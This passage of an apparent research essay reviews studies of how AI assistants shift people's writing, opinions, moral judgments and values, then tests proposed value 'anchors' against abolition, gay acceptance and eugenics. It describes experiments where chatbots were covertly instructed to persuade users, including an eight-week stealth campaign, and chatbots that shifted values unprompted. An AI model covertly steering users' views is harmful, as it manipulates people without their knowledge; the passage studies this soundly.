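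Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which researchers had three language models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance in the texts' complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent, although it rose in one case.

This is weak evidence about values, because the rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning. Sourati and colleagues also had the models rewrite texts by people whose politics or moral values they already knew, then used computer programs to guess those traits. Judging from the rewritten texts, the programs more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and credited writers with stronger moral concerns. Changes in style can therefore make an archive of texts suggest a change in values that never happened.

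Morteza Dehghani, one of the researchers, argues that language shapes how people reason, so more uniform language could also narrow their reasoning (Medzerian, 2026, *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?*). He may be right, but the researchers measured texts and didn't test anyone's reasoning.

### Opinions after writing with AI

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. The favourable assistant shifted views by 0.22 standard deviations, and the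 critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. The researchers did not survey participants again later to see whether the shifts lasted.

Sterling Williams-Ceci has since led the same group in two more experiments with 2,582 participants (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, an assistant suggested phrases that favoured standardized tests in schools. Its users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. People who only read the same arguments as a list moved less than the assistant's users.

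In the second experiment, on topics such as the death penalty, the researchers recorded everyone's opinions weeks before the writing, so they could measure how much each person's views shifted. They didn't test whether the shift lasted for weeks afterwards.

Researchers warned some participants in advance that the AI assistant was biased, and told others straight after they had finished. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' views. About three quarters of the people who had used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. So asking people whether an AI has influenced them is a poor way to find out.

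*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. People who write with an AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and evaluate the AI's ideas instead. This could also happen to members of a citizens' assembly who draft their opening opinions with a writing assistant. Mor Naaman, who heads the research group, writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, and an assembly could easily ask its members to do the same.

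### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind is often good at it. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was talking to. They also cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. People held these beliefs deeply, so firm views offer only limited protection against AI influence. In this case, the influence benefited people by correcting false beliefs.

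Part of an AI's advantage may come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many people thought an AI's position was fixed, which gave them little reason to try to change it. The topics were light, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. If people are equally passive about serious questions, AI would weaken deliberation, which relies on participants objecting to one another's claims.

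In most persuasion experiments, people are paid to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, but only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation.

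The covert campaign shifted people's attitudes by just 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued the point shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income, the covert campaign would have moved about 1 per cent of the vote and the open conversation 21 per cent.

The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned a basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but had warned that people might not choose to have them outside a study. Users rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

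Usage records suggest that such openings are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a week in September 2026, in which about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. Only about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. But people can also let an AI make a value judgment for them when they ask about a job offer or an ageing parent, and a count of political conversations would miss most of these cases.

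The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly swing opinion on a policy by changing its chatbot's instructions. It is much weaker evidence about drift, because everyone in it used AI. If using a chatbot at all makes people more willing to leave decisions to software, that effect would be present in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The covert version of the chatbot could also act only when one topic came up, whereas an assistant that habitually offers to decide for people can do so in almost any conversation.

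The experiment did not clearly show that strong opinions protect people from influence. The covert effect was no smaller for people with stronger views. The open conversation may have moved them less, but that result depends on the method of analysis.

### Moral judgments

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested people on the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced what they judged to be right whether or not it came with an argument. People who follow advice that comes without an argument are deferring rather than being persuaded. They have no reasoning to examine later, so if the advice was bad, reflection can do little to correct the mistake.

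Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with another that kept to non-moral topics.

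| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Avoided moral topics | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to influence them.

Some of the shift could have occurred without the chatbot, however, because of the study's design. The chatbot argued for a stricter view when someone's rating was below five and for a more lenient one when it was above five. People's moral answers are noisy, as Keswani and colleagues found with their kidney patients, so an unusually low answer is likely to be followed by a higher one even if nothing happens in between. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out, but the study is small,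 with only 26 people contributing to the stricter ratings in the table. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed little and inconsistently.

The paper suggests that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those right after the conversation. The study is still the best sign so far that a chatbot can change moral judgments for more than a few days, though it needs repeating with far more people.

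### Values

Values should be harder to move than opinions, since people's ranking of them normally changes slowly over years. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a conversation could shift people's values without anyone intending it. The study asked 200 American adults to advise three strangers on real dilemmas. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, participants completed part of a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values.

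For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value.

Those who had a conversation still shifted toward personal interests, such as success and independence, and away from tradition and concern for others. They moved 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations further than the people who read the summary. Nobody had told the chatbots to do this, just as nobody had told the AI moderators to change how people divided money between charities. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they moved.

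By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The whole session typically took less than half an hour, so the effect faded within minutes.

This is reassuring about people's lasting values, but even a temporary shift may make an anchor unreliable. If someone talks through a change in their values with an assistant and decides right away whether to endorse it, they decide while the assistant's influence is strongest. The written advice in the experiment also kept some of the chatbot's words and ideas, so a decision written down straight after a chat can preserve an influence that later fades from the person's mind. Waiting a day before deciding would be an easy precaution.

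### Experts who rely on AI

Courts and citizens' assemblies also depend on experts, who might be expected to resist an AI's suggestions in their own field. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in cause and effect analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured.

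The experts went with the agent's choice 86 per cent of the time. When the agent favoured a final recommendation, the effect was much smaller (17 percentage points) and could have been due to chance. But knowing only which methods the agent had favoured was enough to predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. When the experts justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

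The experts may have been saving effort on choices they thought unimportant, and choosing a statistical method is different from choosing between values. But judges face a similar risk. A judge could write every word of a ruling and still reach the conclusion that an AI's selection of facts and precedents made likely. Herdağdelen and colleagues could detect the agent's influence only because they had recorded what it favoured. A court would need to keep similar records, since the ruling might not mention the AI.

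### Depth and duration together

The evidence is strong for wording and for opinions in the short term, but much thinner for moral judgments and values:

| What changed | Size of the change | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of writing style (Sourati and colleagues) | Variance down 21 to 50% in rewritten texts | About two years, in published texts |
| Opinions after co-writing (Jakesch and colleagues) | About 0.2 standard deviations | None |
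| Opinions after open persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 standard deviations | None |
| Opinions after covert persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 standard deviations | None after the eight weeks |
| Moral judgments (Teng and colleagues) | 0.5 to 1.2 points out of 9 | 14 to 16 days |
| Value priorities (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Nearly gone by the next task |

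Small shifts could still add up. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60 per cent of the shift remained three weeks later. If people had such a conversation every three weeks, and each one added as much as the first, the total shift would level off at 0.168 / (1 − 0.6), or 0.42 standard deviations.

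The main experiment suggests that the effects don't build up like this. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effects over the eight weeks. People whose usual conversations offered the most openings for covert arguments encountered more than twice as many as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

After a single conversation about values, people seem to return to where they were, as if the outside point E in the loop equations were pulling them back. E may be their own long-held values, but short experiments can't show whether those values are slowly moving too. In the earlier example where E followed the person at a rate of 0.01, E had moved by less than 0.02 after five rounds but eventually reached 0.21. Researchers who studied this person for only a few rounds would probably conclude that AI had no lasting effect.

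### What a decisive study would measure

Nobody seems to have followed people's values through years of AI use and compared them with those of a randomly chosen group. The experiment in which people gave up AI didn't measure values. A decisive study would randomly assign people to assistants with different leanings and follow them for several years. One assistant might emphasize a decision's effects on the user, and another its effects on other people. If the two groups' values diverged, the assistants would be the likely cause. This comparison wouldn't require anyone to give up AI, but detecting an influence that both assistants share would take a third group without conversational AI.

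Researchers would need to measure people's values right after a conversation with an AI, to see what influences a decision at the time, and again after several weeks without one, to see whether any influence lasts.

Studies should also test the judgments that anchors rely on. Every year, participants could judge the same examples of influence, such as the recommender system that got Finley obsessed with jazz. If the users of one assistant gradually came to find more of these examples acceptable, the AI would have changed their standard for legitimate influence, even if their answers about security or benevolence stayed the same. This test would give much more direct evidence about anchors than another experiment on political opinions.

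The required sample size is manageable. If values correlate at 0.53 from one year to the next, as in the Dutch survey, recording everyone's values at the start would reduce the sample needed to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations from about 1,600 people per group to about 1,100. Keeping those people in the study would be harder, since Velez and colleagues lost nearly a fifth of their participants before the final survey.

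Consent is a more serious problem. Participants would have to accept that an assistant might change their values, and telling them afterwards which way it leaned might not undo the change, since this failed in the co-writing experiments. Comparing assistants that people already use would be safer. But in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in nearly the same direction, so such a comparison could miss most of their influence.

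## Whether the anchors can tell moral progress from drift

People who want anchors and people who distrust them also disagree about whether an anchor strong enough to stop drift would have stopped changes that most people now regard as progress. This section tests the anchors on three changes that happened before AI: the British abolition of slavery, the acceptance of same-sex relationships, and the spread of eugenics in the early twentieth century, which most people now regard as a moral disaster. None of these was circular drift, because AI played no part, but people at the time also had to judge whether their values were improving.

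### What could count as progress

We can't tell moral progress from drift by checking whether values have moved closer to ours. Every generation would pass that test by its own standards, including one whose values an AI had corrupted.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tries to avoid this by treating ethics as a tool. In his account, people who live together often ignore one another's needs, which causes conflict, and they invented ethics to deal with the problem. Values make progress when they solve it better. Critics ask whether solving it is always good, since a society could also reduce conflict by teaching its poorest members to accept their place. Buchanan argues in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012) that Kitcher's model is too limited to explain the progress people have already made.

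Kitcher's later work ties moral progress to conversations that, roughly, include everyone affected, use good information, and have people trying to understand each other. Some commentators object that much moral progress came from struggles for power, not from conversation. Kitcher could reply that the test is whether such a conversation would have endorsed the change, whatever caused it.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell list several kinds of moral progress, such as following valid moral rules better and having better motives, but offer no formula for it. They treat the list as provisional because people have so often been wrong about morality. They also reject measuring progress by distance from an ideal society, using a dilemma from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal resembles our own society, it probably shares our blind spots, but if it is very different,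 we know too little about it to be confident that it is ideal.

Instead, they ask whether people formed a judgment under good conditions, with accurate facts, a range of viewpoints and safeguards against bias. Inequality makes these conditions worse. If a society bars women from education, for example, everyday experience will seem to confirm that women can't reason well.

A sceptic can object that we choose these conditions based on our current moral views. Buchanan and Powell partly accept this, since they think people can best judge whether human rights are progress in societies that already respect those rights to some extent. A defender of aristocracy could likewise say that people can best judge aristocracy in societies that are already somewhat aristocratic. But people in 1790 or 1925 also accepted some of the conditions, such as getting the facts right, so we can criticise some of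 their conclusions by standards they shared.

### The abolition of slavery

In 1792, about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions to end the slave trade. Others thought sincerely about the trade and saw nothing wrong with it. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships after his religious conversion and didn't publicly condemn the trade until 1788, more than thirty years after he left it.

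The House of Commons was the nearest thing to a deliberating public. It rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791, backed gradual abolition in 1792, which the House of Lords then shelved, and voted to end the trade in 1807 by 283 to 16. Only a few per cent of the population could vote for its members. Manchester, where over 10,000 people had signed a petition in 1788, had no MP of its own. An assembly chosen by lot from the British public might therefore have acted sooner, but it would still have excluded enslaved people.

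The rights recognized at the time could support either side of the dispute over slavery. An English court ruled in 1772 that a master couldn't force an enslaved man, James Somerset, to leave the country. But colonial law treated enslaved people as property, and owning property was a right. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

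Slavery would have failed a capability test even if enslaved people had seemed content, as some planters claimed. A rule of legitimate change would mostly have allowed the shift in British opinion, because campaigners relied on argument, testimony and a boycott of sugar. Force also played some part, since hundreds of enslaved people died in and after the Jamaican uprising of 1831, which helped persuade Parliament, although Buchanan and Powell describe British abolition as bloodless. Anchoring to a snapshot from 1750, when few Britons questioned slavery, would have blocked abolition.

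### The acceptance of same-sex relationships

In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the share who said sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all" was about 11 per cent in 1973, 41 per cent in 2010 and 58 per cent in 2018. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023. The trend wasn't steady, and the share in Gallup's polls who thought gay relations should be legal fell from 43 per cent in 1977 to 33 per cent in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic.

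Most Americans in 1973 would therefore have endorsed their disapproval. An assembly drawn from them would have started with a large majority against acceptance. Its gay members would have had good reason to stay silent, because by speaking from experience they could lose their jobs and, in most states, would be admitting to a crime. Buchanan and Powell describe this kind of distortion, in which discrimination hides the evidence against it.

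In 1957, a smaller group that heard evidence for longer did go further than the public. All but one member of a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men, though the committee didn't call them morally acceptable. In 2013, an Irish convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair backed same-sex marriage with 79 per cent of the vote, and 62 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum two years later.

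Rights as American courts then understood them would have allowed people to become more accepting of gay people but not required it. As late as 1986, the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy by five votes to four. A capability test would have favoured acceptance, because the old laws stopped people from forming relationships openly. A rule of legitimate change would have favoured it too, since many people changed their minds freely after a friend or relative came out. An AI anchored to a snapshot of values from 1973 would still disapprove.

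### The spread of eugenics

Eugenics was a movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. More than 30 American states eventually had one, and they sterilised over 60,000 people.

In a 1937 poll by *Fortune* magazine, about two thirds of Americans supported sterilizing "mental defectives". More education might not have changed their minds, because school textbooks taught eugenics and many scientists supported it. Idealizing people by giving them the expert knowledge of 1925 could have made them more supportive of eugenics.

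State legislatures repeatedly voted for the sterilisation of people in institutions, who had no seats in those legislatures. But deliberation didn't always lead to this result. The British House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

Several state courts struck down sterilisation laws, but in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. The case concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman whose lawyer had close ties to the institution that wanted to sterilise her. Witnesses described Buck, her mother and her baby daughter as mentally deficient, though the daughter later made her school's honour roll.

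A capability test would have forbidden compulsory sterilisation because it violates bodily integrity. A snapshot from 1880, before such laws existed, would have blocked it too, but a snapshot from 1930 would have preserved it.

### The verdicts compared

The table gives each anchor's likely verdict on the change at the time. "Contested" means that the evidence supports more than one answer.

| Anchor | Abolition, Britain, about 1790 | Acceptance of same-sex relationships, US, about 1973 | Compulsory sterilisation, US, about 1925 |
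|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Contested | Blocks | Allows |
| Deliberation among those then admitted | Contested | Probably blocks | Mostly allows |
| Rights then recognised | Allows if owners are paid | Allows, but doesn't require | Contested |
| Capability test | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Rule of legitimate change | Allows | Allows | Contested |
| Snapshot from a generation or more earlier | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

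The capability test gets all three cases right by present standards, but this is partly hindsight. Nussbaum wrote her list after abolition and after eugenics had lost respectability. A committee writing a list in 1925 might have counted only people it considered mentally fit, or argued that sterilisation protected the capabilities of future children, much as eugenicists claimed to be sparing children from misery.

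The rule of legitimate change is hardest to apply to eugenics. Its supporters won people over with lectures, books and exhibits at state fairs, and those people remained free to change their minds, as many later did. The public's change of values therefore seems to pass both of Ammann's tests, that people determined the change themselves and that they could still redirect it. The sterilisation policy fails both, because the people sterilised had no real say and couldn't reverse the operation. Kanwal and Tran's limit on factual error might also have ruled out the false claims about heredity, but only if whoever applied it had listened to the geneticists who were already expressing doubts.

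These three cases can't show which anchor is best. A rule that allowed every change would get two of them right, and one that blocked every change would get one right. The cases are more useful for showing how each anchor fails.

### Asking models trained on old text

Researchers have begun to study changing values with language models trained on historical text. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3, a modern language model, on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st to create stand-ins for the people of that century. They used a questionnaire to measure each stand-in's values on 19 dimensions. An AI then interacted with the stand-ins in chronological order. Its three tasks were to keep up with their values, to anticipate later values, and to do well when the stand-ins also learned from it, as people do in the loop.

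Qiu and colleagues compared an AI retrained on each century's preferences with one that extended past trends into the future. On the task that imitates the feedback loop between humans and AI, the best trend-based method scored 38.96, while two versions of plain retraining scored 38.65 and 36.65. On the other two tasks, plain retraining did slightly better than extending trends when both used the training method that usually scored higher. The researchers call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

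A more basic problem is that their measure of progress is valid only if history went in the right direction. They avoid assuming which values are right, but an AI scores well on the last two tasks by bringing values closer to those of later centuries. Each step also covers a century, so the measure could miss a change like the rise and fall of eugenics, which gained and lost most of its support within one. An AI that extended trends could have made the error of eugenics worse. If support for sterilisation had risen from 50 to 65 per cent in a decade (invented figures), the AI would have continued the line and acted as if support were already 80 per cent.

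Qiu and colleagues also found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that further training on old text makes a modern model's style convincing enough to fool an automated judge, but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that researchers may need to train models on old text from the start.

Several groups have since done so. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on text from before 1913 and limited its answers to vocabulary from historical documents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used English text from before 1931, but their model still knows some details of the Second World War because later text slipped through the filters. They also used a modern AI to grade its answers during training, which they admit shaped its behaviour,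 and an earlier version talked in lists after this training.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, on 12 contested moral topics, including same-sex relations and interracial marriage. The two models took opposite sides on ten. Eight of the topics came from old Gallup polls, and talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on only five of these, so it is an unreliable guide to what people thought.

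They then had 240 people talk to one of the models and predict its moral views. Participants who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. With GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talking to a model of the past can make people less nostalgic, but the participants were judging 1930 by present standards, so the experiment can't show whether values have improved.

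A more direct test of the anchors would be to give a model whose training text ends in 1925 the arguments for and against sterilisation and see what it endorsed. That text would be a serious limitation, because people in institutions rarely published anything. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report a similar warning in *History LLMs*, that such models inherit the gaps in surviving archives. The models also inherit prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, one of which responded to a period phrase about Jews with a hostile stereotype.

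### The harm of blocking a good change

An anchor that blocks too much change can do harm. Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is harmful because a society that stopped people from developing new values would take away their freedom to shape their own lives. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds, since they have often been wrong about what matters.

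AI could cause this harm without forbidding anything. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of how writing values down as simple measures narrows people's attention. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications by its existing criteria. A human reader might notice an unusual applicant and realise that the criteria left out something important. The AI rejects that applicant more reliably than a person would, so the company never learns of the omission. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, static alignment delayed people's adjustment, but here people may not notice they have something to learn.

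Safety training can have a similar effect. *Token and Taboo* points out that developers train models to be harmless by current norms, although moral progress sometimes requires questioning those norms. For example, a model trained on the American norms of 1850 might have refused to help anyone defend interracial relationships.

An anchor that fixed only people's deepest values, on the grounds that those shouldn't change, would have allowed both abolitionism and eugenics. Abolitionists appealed to values their opponents already held, with the slogan "Am I not a man and a brother?" Eugenicists also appealed to widely shared values, such as the health of children and the relief of suffering.

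### Permitting too much and forbidding too much

A snapshot forbids too much, because it blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Rights can also forbid too much when they protect what powerful people already have, as property rights did for slave owners. More often they permit too much, as when the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution left Carrie Buck unprotected. A rule of legitimate change also permits too much when people freely persuade one another of something terrible.

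Reflective endorsement and deliberation tend to follow the opinions people start with, so they can err in either direction. They would have allowed sterilisation in 1925 and blocked acceptance of same-sex relationships in 1973. They did worst where the people affected had no voice or couldn't safely use it. Buchanan and Powell recommend taking the concerns of marginalised people seriously and tolerating bold "experiments of living", which let others see how a different way of life turns out. Both would have helped gay people in 1973, and a hearing with an independent lawyer might have saved Carrie Buck from sterilisation.

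The errors in a capability floor depend on who writes it and whom they count. It permits too much if they leave some people out, and a mistaken requirement makes it forbid too much.

Blocking a change when in doubt isn't always the cautious choice, because delay can do harm as irreversible as Carrie Buck's sterilisation. After the Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, British ships carried roughly half a million more people from Africa into slavery before the British trade ended.
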